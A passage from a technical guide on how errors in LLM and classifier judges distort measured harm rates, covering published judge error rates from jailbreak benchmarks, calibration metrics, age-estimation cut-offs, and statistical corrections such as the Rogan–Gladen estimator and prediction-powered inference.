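*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found such a reversal in real data, though the judges were assessing correctness rather than harm. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 71.8%, a gap of 4.8 points. Two LLM judges, which saw the models' reasoning but not their final answers, put Qwen ahead by 12.7 and 11.5 points. One of them, Mistral Large, rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers and about 1% of Qwen's.

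On law questions, Mistral Large overestimated both models' scores by about 39 points but estimated the difference between them almost exactly. A correct comparison of two models is therefore not evidence that either model's rate is correct.

A judge's error rates can differ between systems for several reasons. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe style of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. They also suggest that error rates may vary with response length. Collot and colleagues warn that LLM judges may favour responses from related models. Errors can also differ between groups of people, such as those shown in images.

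### Error rates that evaluators have published

Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, rarely report how well the judge performs on each model. Several publications from 2026 do give error rates for such judges, and they show how large the errors can be, although they cover harmful responses in general rather than legal categories.

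#### MLCommons

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested eight open models on 264 requests across 11 hazard categories, including hate and child sexual exploitation. It submitted each request both plainly and as a jailbreak, and a group of LLM judges assessed the responses. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the judges labeled 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as hazardous.

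These error rates come from a validation set of 859 responses. Nine people labelled the first 40, and one reviewer labelled the rest. MLCommons also used this set to choose among candidate judges, which tends to make the chosen judge look more accurate than it is.

Under the formula, a judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses should report a harm rate of at least 37.9%, even for a perfectly safe model. But the benchmark's reported rates were 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks, and just 1.56% for plain requests about violent crime. The judges must therefore have flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the validation set. The validation responses may have been harder to judge, and they came from only 15 underlying requests. So the published error rates don't apply to the benchmark's responses, and using them to correct its results would give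 negative harm rates.

Maple and colleagues warn against treating the reported rates as precise, but consider the judges stable enough to grade models relative to a reference model. They divide each model's reported rate by the reference model's rate, and grade a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 as "Good" and a ratio of 3 or more as "Poor".

However, dividing a model's reported rate by the reference model's does not remove the effect of false flags, even if the judges make the same errors on every model. Suppose the judges catch 83.6% of hazardous responses and flag 10% of safe ones. If the reference model has a true rate of 2% and another model has a true rate of 8%, the second model's rate is four times as high and it should get a "Poor". Their reported rates would be 11.5% and 15.9%, a ratio of about 1.4, so the second model would get a "Good", although it would still rank below the reference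 model.

Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may also vary between models, hazards and types of request. If so, even the order may be wrong. They also found that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge, which affects the benchmark's main finding that jailbreaks increase harmful responses. For child sexual exploitation, the reported rate rose from 5.21% to 14.78% under jailbreaks, but some of that increase could come from more false flags rather than more harm.

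#### FAR.AI

The research organisation FAR.AI publishes a leaderboard of how well leading models resist jailbreaks on weapons and cyberattacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that combines three scores from GPT-5.4-mini and flags a response only if all three reach their cut-offs. This keeps false flags low but adds misses. Requiring a "yes" on every element of an offence has a similar effect.

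FAR.AI staff labelled 600 responses to check the judge. Overall, the judge missed 23.6% of harmful responses and flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. The table breaks down the results by type of harm and by model.

| Responses | Harmful ones missed | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of harm** | | |
| Biological | 20 of 60 (33.3%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Chemical | 8 of 42 (19.0%) | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
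| Cyber | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 0 of 92 (0%) |
| Explosives | 14 of 52 (26.9%) | 1 of 85 (1.2%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 2 of 91 (2.2%) |
| **Model** | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 of 85 (24.7%) | 4 of 87 (4.6%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 37 of 161 (23.0%) | 2 of 67 (3.0%) |
| GPT-5.5 | No harmful responses | 2 of 100 (2.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No harmful responses | 0 of 100 (0%) |

The judge's miss rates differ enough between types of harm to distort a comparison. If 30% of responses were harmful in both biology and cyber, the judge would report 20% for biology and about 27% for cyber. The samples are small, though, so the real difference in miss rates could be much smaller or larger than the table shows.

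Timm and colleagues conclude that the errors don't affect comparisons between models. The similar miss rates for Gemini and Grok support this. The labellers found no harmful responses from GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so the judge's miss rate for them is unknown. Finding none in 200 responses is good evidence that these two models rarely gave harmful answers in the tests. But the leaderboard's main results are for their successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and the check did not include responses from either.

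The miss rate also depends on how FAR.AI selected the responses. For Gemini and Grok, it picked roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, and 58 of the 206 unflagged ones (28%) were harmful. If the judge flagged only 20% of all responses from these models, unflagged responses would be far more common than in the sample. If the share of harmful responses in each group stayed the same, the judge would then miss about 54% of harmful responses, more than twice the published figure.

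#### Four judges on the same responses

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 responses. Three people labelled each response, and their majority label served as the reference. Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the responses were harmful, and they can also be used to calculate the rate each judge would report.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Precision | Accuracy | Reported rate |
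|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 90.1% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 77.2% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 62.1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 57.1% | 3% |

The reported rate for the same responses ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The HarmBench classifier was trained for this task, while the others are small general models given a short prompt that Gao did not try to improve. Larger models or better prompts might do much better.

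Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false flags. For the HarmBench classifier, this lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true rate of 45%. But it doesn't correct for harms the judge misses, so for Qwen2.5-7B it lowers a rate that is already far too low, from 8.4% to 7.9%. Gao acknowledges that the method fails for judges with low sensitivity, which need a correction that uses both error rates.

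#### A correction that changes the order

The HarmBench classifier did far worse in a larger study, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), which collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the classifier and three other judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Accuracy also depended on the model under test. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged about 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% from a larger Gemma model.

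The low scores are partly due to which responses the team labelled. To save effort, it labelled only those that a separate judge had already flagged, and people considered 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. This excluded most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, so the four judges would probably be more accurate on an ordinary sample. A classifier can therefore be 90% accurate on one validation set and close to chance on another.

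Schwinn and colleagues also compared the success rates of several jailbreak techniques before and after multiplying each rate by the judge's precision for that technique. In one comparison, the technique with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after this adjustment.

That technique makes many attempts at each request and counts a success if the judge flags any response. More attempts therefore raise the chance of a false success as well as a real one. If a judge with 98% specificity checks 50 harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one.

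The corrected order of the techniques could also be wrong. Multiplying by precision doesn't account for harmful responses the judge missed, and because the team labelled only flagged responses, its data can't show whether the judge missed more harm for some techniques than for others.

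## What do a judge's scores mean, and where should the cut-off lie?

A judge that scores items from 0 to 1 and flags everything above 0.5 treats an item with a score of 0.51 the same as one with a score of 0.99. An evaluator who keeps the scores can use the difference between them, and can even estimate a harm rate without a cut-off. But this works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, and falling between 0 and 1 doesn't guarantee that.

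A trained classifier usually produces a score directly. With a language model, the evaluator can ask for a probability as part of the answer, or can compare the model's *token probabilities* for "unsafe" and "safe". The model computes these probabilities for every possible next piece of text.

### What calibration means

A judge is *calibrated* if its scores match how often items belong to the category. Of all the items it scores at 0.8, 80% belong, and of all the items it scores at 0.1, 10% do. In symbols, for every score s:

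P(in the category | score = s) = s

Researchers agree on this definition, but *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) notes that they disagree on how to measure a judge's deviation from it. The usual method is to sort the validation set into bins by score and compare each bin's mean score with the share of its items that belong to the category. A *reliability diagram* plots this share against the mean score. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high.

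The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap across the bins, with each bin weighted by its number of items:

ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin / all items) × |share in the category − mean score|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 items:

| Scores | Items | Mean score | Share in the category | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
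| 0.2 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.076.

Many studies instead measure whether the judge's *confidence* in its verdict matches how often the verdict is right. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) defines calibration this way. The difference matters when estimating rates. The judge in the running example classifies 97.9% of images correctly. If it stated 97.9% confidence in every verdict, its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, even though only 31% of the images it flags are illegal. The corresponding scores would be 0.979 for each flagged image and 0.021 for each of the others. Their average would be 4.8%, which is further from the true rate of 1% than the 2.88% that the judge flags.

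### Weaknesses of the calibration error

The ECE depends on the number of bins, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. It also tends to be too high in small samples, because chance alone produces gaps. According to *V-ECE* (2026), even a perfectly calibrated model gets a value above zero.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) adds that the exact ECE, computed without bins, can jump when the scores barely change. If half of the images are illegal and a judge scores every image at 0.5, its ECE is zero. If it then scores the illegal images at 0.499 and the lawful ones at 0.501, its ECE is about 0.5.

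A low ECE also doesn't show that the scores are informative. If 1% of images are illegal, a judge that scores every image at 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the illegal ones. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) reports a similar result. Standard recalibration methods cut the ECE of several models to below 0.03, in many cases from above 0.4, but largely by squeezing the scores into a narrow range around the overall average.

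One alternative is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the judge's score and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a judge that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. The Brier score needs no bins and rewards a judge for distinguishing items with outcome 1 from items with outcome 0.

### Estimating a rate without a cut-off

If a judge is calibrated, its mean score equals the true rate, apart from sampling error. Suppose 100 images score 0.9 and 900 score 0.1. About 90 images in each group are illegal, so the expected rate is 18%, which is also the mean score. Counting only the images that score above 0.5 would give 10%, because this leaves out the illegal images with low scores.

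*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) notes that probabilities often give better estimates of a rate than verdicts do, but that getting calibrated probabilities from a language model remains an open challenge. Uncalibrated scores can be far off. In a simulation in Wu and Resnick's *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), a strong classifier's raw scores averaged 39.7% when the true rate was 20%. After the researchers calibrated the scores on up to 2,000 labelled items, the average was 20.4%.

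*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the gap between the mean score and the true rate is never larger than the calibration error (ECE). In the table above, the mean score is 32% and the true rate is 24.4%. The gap of 7.6 points equals the ECE because the scores are too high in every bin. For a rare harm, this limit is too loose to be much use. With a true rate of 1%, even an excellent-looking ECE of 0.02 allows a mean score of 3%.

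### When the harm rate changes

A judge can be calibrated on one set of items and badly miscalibrated on another, even if it treats each kind of item exactly as before. For example, a judge that gives every image a score of either 0.9 or 0.1 might be perfectly calibrated on 10,000 images, half of them illegal, but badly miscalibrated on 10,000 images of which 1% are illegal.

| | Half illegal | 1% illegal |
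|---|---|---|
| Illegal images with a score of 0.9 | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Lawful images with a score of 0.9 | 500 of 5,000 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Share illegal among images scored 0.9 | 90% | 8.3% |
| Mean score | 50% | 18.6% |

A score of 0.9 now means a chance of about 8%, and the mean score is more than 18 times the true rate. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds:

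new odds = old odds × (odds of the category in the new set / odds of the category in the old set)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an item belongs to the category. The overall odds of the category were 1 to 1 in the old set and are 1 to 99 in the new one, so an item with the same score in the new set has odds of 9 to 99, or one chance in 12.

The evaluator can't simply convert the scores with this formula, because it requires the new true rate, which the evaluator is trying to find. Wu and Resnick calibrated two simulated classifiers where 20% of items were in the category, then applied them without the conversion where 60% were. The average score rose to only 52.6% for the strong classifier and 23.9% for the weak one. The weak classifier's scores provide little information about individual items, so most of its calibrated scores stay close to the old rate.

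An alternative is to assume that the judge still scores both harmful and harmless items as it did before, and to search for the mix of the two that best reproduces the new scores. In the same simulation, this gave 60.2% for the strong classifier and 60.5% for the weak one.

But the search can fail just as badly when its assumption is wrong. Wu and Resnick also simulated a change in which each score kept its meaning but high scores became more common. For the weak classifier, the true rate was 33.4%. Averaging gave 33.3%, while the search gave 98%.

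So the evaluator has to think about why the rate might have changed. Age affects how a person looks, so if an image generator starts to show more 15-year-olds, they will probably get the same scores as before, but a given score will mean a higher chance that the person shown is 15. Indecency may work the other way round, because a jury decides it from what the image shows. If users start to ask for more revealing pictures, a picture with given content is just as indecent as before, so the scores may keep their old meaning.

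### Are language models' scores calibrated?

When language models act as judges, they are usually overconfident. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. The expected calibration error (ECE) of their token probabilities ranged from 0.13 to 0.37. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models to choose the better of two answers and state their confidence. Their ECE ranged from 0.12 to 0.74. GPT-4o chose correctly about half the time and had an ECE of 0.39.

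The studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated. Stated confidence was better for all six of Hu's models, with an ECE between 0.04 and 0.19. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) also found stated confidence better, though the highest stated probabilities were still too high. Answers that the judge gave an average 0.88 chance of winning won 76% of the time. But Wang and colleagues, who had models rate texts on 14 social-science measures, found that one type of token probability was better calibrated than stated confidence. An evaluator therefore has to test both on the task at hand.

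Models trained for moderation are somewhat better calibrated. Hu found an average ECE of 0.13 for four of them and 0.205 for the general models. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the best average ECE was 0.14 for users' requests and 0.11 for chatbots' responses. Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the response. Llama Guard's ECE was 0.105 on responses from Llama 2 and 0.494 on those from Solar, so comparing the two chatbots by mean score could be badly misleading.

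Stronger models may be better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had Brier scores of 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367. But the models in that test were answering questions, not judging answers. When Afrin and Shihab had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether answers were correct, its Brier score was 0.232. That was much better than the average of 0.414 for eight small models, but only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 0.5.

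Evaluators can often correct overconfidence with *temperature scaling*. They divide the log-odds of every score by a single number, chosen using labelled items, which pulls all scores towards 0.5. For Hu's models, this number was between 2.7 and 9.0. Dividing by 9.0 turns a raw score of 0.99 into 0.62. The scaling cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdict.

However, about half of Hu's items were harmful, so the repaired scores are probabilities only for data with that share of harmful items. Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 85% of harmless items, also had a much larger calibration error on harmless items (0.73) than on harmful ones (0.03). On a real platform, where nearly everything is harmless, the error on harmless items would largely determine the overall error.

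Recalibrating a judge on one type of task doesn't always improve its scores on another. When Afrin and Shihab tested this using *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, the Brier score got worse in 34% of cases. With temperature scaling based on 16 labelled items from the new task, it got worse in 9%, so a few labels from the new task can be more useful than many from a different one.

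Dropping the items a judge is unsure about can move an estimate further from the human result. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to rate sentences from US central bank minutes and estimated how strongly policymakers' stance followed inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's ratings. When they kept only the ratings with stated confidence above 90%, the slope fell to 0.026.

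### When the law draws a line on a scale

Some legal thresholds are set on a continuous quantity, most notably age. Suppose an age estimator is right on average, its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 years, and it flags anyone whose estimated age is under 18.

| True age | Chance of an estimate under 18 |
|---|---|
| 14 | 84% |
| 17 | 60% |
| 20 | 31% |
| 25 | 4% |
| 30 | 0.1% |

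The estimator mistakes about 40% of 17-year-olds for adults. It also mistakes about 31% of 20-year-olds for minors but almost never makes that error with 30-year-olds, so its specificity depends on the ages of the adults being judged. The next table shows the results for four sets of 10,000 people, each with 100 minors (a true rate of 1%).

| Age of the 100 minors | Age of the 9,900 adults | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Reported rate |
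|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 30 | 60 | 13 | 0.73% |
| 14 | 30 | 84 | 13 | 0.97% |
| 14 | 25 | 84 | 397 | 4.8% |
| 14 | 20 | 84 | 3,055 | 31.4% |

The same estimator slightly underestimates the true rate in one population and gives more than 30 times the true rate in another. Testing it on photographs of people of all ages would reveal little about how well it performs on images from a generator whose users mostly ask for young adults. Unlike this estimator, real ones also have errors that vary with sex and ethnicity.

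The error in the estimator's count of minors depends on how many people are close to 18 on each side. If a set contains 100 people at each year of age around 18, the estimator mistakes about 160 adults for minors and about 160 minors for adults, so the count is right. If the set instead contains 300 people at each year above 18 and 100 at each year below, the estimator mistakes about 480 adults for minors and still misses about 160 minors, so the count is about 320 too high. Halving the standard deviation would halve all these errors.

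Turning the estimated age into a probability doesn't avoid the problem. If the minors are 14 and the adults 30, someone with an estimated age of 16 has about an 80% chance of being a minor. If the adults are 20 instead, the chance is about 1.5%.

Narrow age bands, such as the German one from 14 to 17, are harder still. Someone who has just turned 16 is in the middle of that band, but the estimator would place them in it only 38% of the time.

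### Buffer ages

Shops cannot legally sell alcohol to minors, so they often ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. Such a *buffer age* makes sense when missing a minor is much worse than inconveniencing an adult. Raising the age estimator's cut-off from 18 to 25 would let it catch 98% of 17-year-olds instead of 60%.

This would also produce many more false flags. In the set with 100 people aged 17 and 9,900 aged 30, the reported rate would rise from 0.73% to 11.4%, and nearly all of the flagged people would be adults. That may be acceptable if the next step is an identity check, but the number of people flagged is not an estimate of the number of minors.

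An evaluator who wants to avoid exaggeration might move the cut-off the other way and count only people who look under 12. The result is not necessarily a minimum, because even a strict cut-off can overstate a rare category if enough people are just outside it. For example, if the minors are 14 and the adults 20, the estimator would flag about 31 minors and 225 adults, for a reported rate of 2.6%.

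### Scores and standards of proof

In a civil case, a claim usually has to be more likely true than not, which suggests a cut-off of 0.5. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and generally refuse to put a number on it, but people often suggest 95%, so a cut-off of 0.95 might seem to count images that are criminal by that standard.

Most judges' scores can't be read as the probability that an image is illegal. If a judge is calibrated on a set in which half the images are illegal, but only 1% of the images it now sees are, an image with a score of 0.95 has a 16% chance of being illegal. An image with a score of 0.5 has a 1% chance, the same as an image picked at random. An image would need a score of about 0.9995 to have a 95% chance of being illegal.

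Even an accurate probability applies only to the question the judge answered. A score of 0.95 for "this image shows a nude adult" is not evidence that the adult didn't consent.

Courts also want evidence about the particular case. In a well-known puzzle, 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 of them have paid. Any one spectator probably didn't pay, but many lawyers would hesitate to hold that person liable on those numbers alone. An automated judge's score is similar, because it reflects how often items like the one being scored are illegal.

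A standard of proof is the wrong cut-off for counting illegal images, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. If 1,000 images each have a 40% chance of being illegal, a cut-off of 0.5 counts none of them, though about 400 are illegal. If each has a 60% chance, it counts all 1,000, though only about 600 are illegal. A cut-off of 0.95 counts none in either case. A strict cut-off can support a minimum estimate when the scores are calibrated on the material in question. If 200 images score 0.95 or more, at least about 190 of them should be illegal.

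### A cut-off for removing or for counting

When a platform decides whether to remove an item, the best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If leaving an illegal item up is ten times as bad as removing a lawful one, the platform should remove everything with at least a 1 in 11 chance of being illegal, a cut-off of about 0.09. If wrongful removal is ten times as bad, the cut-off should be about 0.91. When the goal is to count illegal items, a missed item and a false flag matter equally, and the best cut-off is the one that produces as many missed items as false flags.

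The best judge can differ for the same reason. Hu compared models by their total errors, weighted by seriousness, and found that OLMo 2 7B was the best of the general models when at most 5% of the content was harmful and false alarms and misses had equal weight. It rarely flags harmless items, although it misses 54% of harmful ones. But at the error rates Hu measured, it would flag about 10% of the content when only 1% is harmful.

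Suppose the judge in the running example had a much higher cut-off, at which it caught 65 of the 100 illegal images and wrongly flagged 35 lawful ones. It would flag exactly 100 images, so the reported rate would be 1%, which is correct. This cut-off might be unacceptable for deciding which images to remove, since it would leave more than a third of the illegal images online. The errors also cancel only at this true rate, so if the true rate doubled to 2%, the judge would report about 1.65%.

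Recalibrating the scores can also change how many items score above a fixed cut-off. Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling, fitted on other tasks, and kept the cut-off at 0.5. The share of items above it fell from 74% to 37%, with the same judges and items.

An evaluator who needs both to remove harmful content and to estimate how common it is can use the cut-off that works best for removal, measure how often the judge errs at that cut-off, and use those error rates to correct the count.

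## How can the rate be corrected and given a confidence interval?

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can undo the distortion by turning the formula for the reported rate around:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction, called the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, for medical screening tests in 1978. It subtracts the false positive rate from the reported rate, then divides by Youden's J to reverse the shrinkage that the judge's errors cause. In the running example, (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.01, so the corrected rate equals the true rate of 1%.

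Some rates don't need correcting. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest uses the judge's uncorrected rate until the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the reported rate, or until the judge's bias is nearly as large as the changes the company wants to detect. In the running example, the false positive rate is about seven tenths of the reported rate, well above the first threshold.

The correction gives exactly 1% because the example treats the error rates as known. In practice the evaluator has to estimate them, and small mistakes in the estimates can change the corrected rate a lot. Suppose the validation set contains 500 lawful images. A judge with a specificity of 98% will flag 10 of them on average. If it flags only 5, the evaluator will estimate the specificity at 99% and the corrected rate at 2.1%. If it flags 15, the corrected rate will be −0.1%.

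### Building the interval

A confidence interval for the corrected rate therefore has to include the uncertainty about the judge as well as the sampling error. Lee and colleagues use this variance:

variance = (A + B + C) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

- A = reported rate × (1 − reported rate) / number of images judged
- B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of lawful images in the validation set
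- C = (true rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of illegal images in the validation set

The evaluator substitutes the corrected rate for the unknown true rate. The 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The next table applies this to the running example, treating the 10,000 images as a random sample of the generator's output. The validation set has 200 illegal images and either 500 or 10,000 lawful ones.

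| | 500 lawful images | 10,000 lawful images |
|---|---|---|
| A: sampling error (millionths) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| B: specificity (millionths) | 38.4 | 1.9 |
| C: sensitivity (millionths) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Margin of error (percentage points) | ±1.43 | ±0.49 |
| 95% interval | 0% to 2.4% | 0.5% to 1.5% |

With 500 lawful images, specificity accounts for 93% of the total uncertainty. The false positive rate applies to the 99% of images that are lawful, so misjudging it by one percentage point shifts the corrected rate by more than a point. Misjudging sensitivity affects only the 1% that are illegal.

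Judging a million images instead of 10,000 would only shrink the margin from ±1.43 to ±1.38 points. Lee and colleagues suggest running a pilot with about 10 items of each kind, then dividing the validation set between the two kinds according to the judge's error rates and the reported rate. For this judge, their rule gives about 15 lawful images for every illegal one. Spending the same 700 labels that way would only reduce the margin to ±1.27 points, and the interval would still reach zero.

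The plain formula can be unreliable with small validation sets. For instance, if the judge makes no errors on 50 lawful images, the formula assigns no uncertainty to the judge's specificity. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each class in the validation set, make a similar adjustment to the reported rate, and cut off the interval at 0% and 100%. In the example with 500 lawful images, this gives an interval of 0% to 2.3%.

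Another method, the *bootstrap*, needs no variance formula. The evaluator repeatedly redraws both the judged outputs and the validation set at random, with replacement, recalculates the corrected rate each time, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used the bootstrap in a test of authoritarian attitudes in 17 language models. EuroLLM 9B's open answers to questionnaire items had a corrected rate of 52.1%, with an interval from 33% to 100%, which shows little more than that the rate is at least a third.

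Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a rate is below a threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that makes the pass mark stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. In the running example, with 500 lawful images in the validation set, the one-sided 95% upper limit would be about 2.2%, so the evaluator couldn't certify that the rate is below 2%. With 10,000, the upper limit would be about 1.4%.

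### Prediction-powered inference

The other main correction doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator draws a random subset of the images, obtains reference labels for it, and measures how far the judge's verdicts are from the labels on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*:

corrected rate = share flagged in the large set + average of (reference label − verdict) in the labelled subset

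Labels and verdicts count as 1 for illegal and 0 for lawful. Suppose the evaluator labels 1,000 random images from the generator in the running example. On average, 10 are illegal and the judge flags 28.8, so the label minus the verdict averages −1.88 percentage points. Adding this to the reported rate of 2.88% gives a corrected rate of 1%.

The evaluator could also ignore the judge and report that 10 of the 1,000 labelled images are illegal. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for comparing the methods. Each method in the table uses labels for 1,000 randomly chosen images, and every method except the first also uses the judge's verdicts on 10,000 other images.

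| Method | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±0.62 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.07 |
| Prediction-powered, unweighted | ±0.94 |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | ±0.53 |

Using the judge makes the unweighted estimate less precise than an estimate from the labels alone. The judge disagrees with the reference label on about 21 of the 1,000 images (20 false flags and one miss), while only 10 images are illegal. The judge's error rate is therefore harder to estimate precisely than the rate of illegal images.

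The weighted version, often called PPI++, starts from the labels and lets the judge adjust them:

corrected rate = share illegal in the labelled subset + weight × (share flagged in the large set − share flagged in the labelled subset)

If the labelled subset happens to contain unusually many flagged images, it probably also contains unusually many illegal ones, so the formula lowers the estimate. A weight of 1 gives the unweighted version, and a weight of 0 uses only the labels. The best weight here, about 0.28, reduces the margin from ±0.62 to ±0.53 points, as much as about 330 extra labels would.

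Even this modest gain depends on choosing the weight well, and the evaluator has to estimate it from the same scarce labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that the weighted version can do worse than the labels alone if there are few labels or the judge is poor. For data that follow a bell curve, it does better only if the correlation between verdicts and labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. With 20 labels, that threshold is 0.24. Using the same labels to choose the weight and estimate the rate also tends to make intervals too narrow. The usual solution is to choose the weight on one half of the labels, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results.

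### What each correction assumes

The Rogan–Gladen correction requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on the validation set as on the material being measured. The validation set can contain any proportion of illegal images, which is useful when the harm is rare. Prediction-powered inference requires no assumptions about the judge, but the labelled images must be a random sample of the material being measured.

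Breaking either condition can ruin the estimate. Suppose an evaluator applies prediction-powered inference to the validation set of 200 illegal and 500 lawful images. The judge flags 190 of the 700 images, 10 fewer than are labeled illegal, so the correction adds 10/700, or 1.4 percentage points. This raises the estimate from 2.88% to 4.3%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure.

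Rogan–Gladen would handle that validation set correctly, but it fails if the lawful images in the set are too easy for the judge to classify. If they are mostly landscapes and the judge flags only 0.5% of them, the corrected rate is 2.7%. A larger validation set of the same kind would only narrow the interval around that wrong number. The error rates can also change with the mix of people shown in the images, if the judge errs more on some groups than on others.

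Dobi and colleagues avoid both problems by sampling the validation items the same way as the items for the daily measurement, instead of using whatever labelled items are at hand. This requires more labelling when violations are rare, because most of the items people label are harmless.

### Why two teams recommend different corrections

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimator. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity at 21 different true rates, using 1,000 scored items and 200 validation items. The ordinary interval around the reported rate almost never contained the true rate, except near the true rate at which false positives and false negatives cancel. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. In another simulation, they kept the true rate in the test data at 50% and varied the rate in the validation set from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen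 remained unbiased, while unweighted prediction-powered inference did not.

Chen and colleagues recommend the weighted version of prediction-powered inference. In their simulations, its intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of the unweighted version. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the weighted ones.

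They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same pairs of answers, and a random 10% of the human votes served as reference labels. The 90% intervals for how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the weighted version, 35 to 44 with the unweighted version and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

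The teams differ mainly because Chen and colleagues always drew their labels at random from the data they were measuring, while Lee and colleagues had in mind a fixed validation set that an evaluator collects once and uses on new data. Neither team's main simulations focus on rare harms. Chen and colleagues didn't simulate true rates below 10%, although their formulas give the same ranking of methods at 1%, as the table above shows.

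Several newer methods combine features of both. *Maximum likelihood* estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates as the values that best fit all the labels and verdicts together. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough random labels and yes-or-no verdicts, it is as precise as the weighted version. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds on maximum likelihood and can also let the judge's error rates vary between parts of the data.

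### How many labels can a judge save?

Even unlimited free verdicts can save only so many labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the labelled items are a simple random sample, no unbiased method can stretch the labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and reference labels. In the running example ρ is 0.52, so the limit is 1.38. At best, 1,000 labels plus the judge are worth 1,380 labels without it.

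High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same chatbot answer as a human in 68% of 39,716 comparisons, but the correlation between their choices was only 0.18. By the formula, GPT-5.2's verdicts could increase the effective number of human labels by only 3%.

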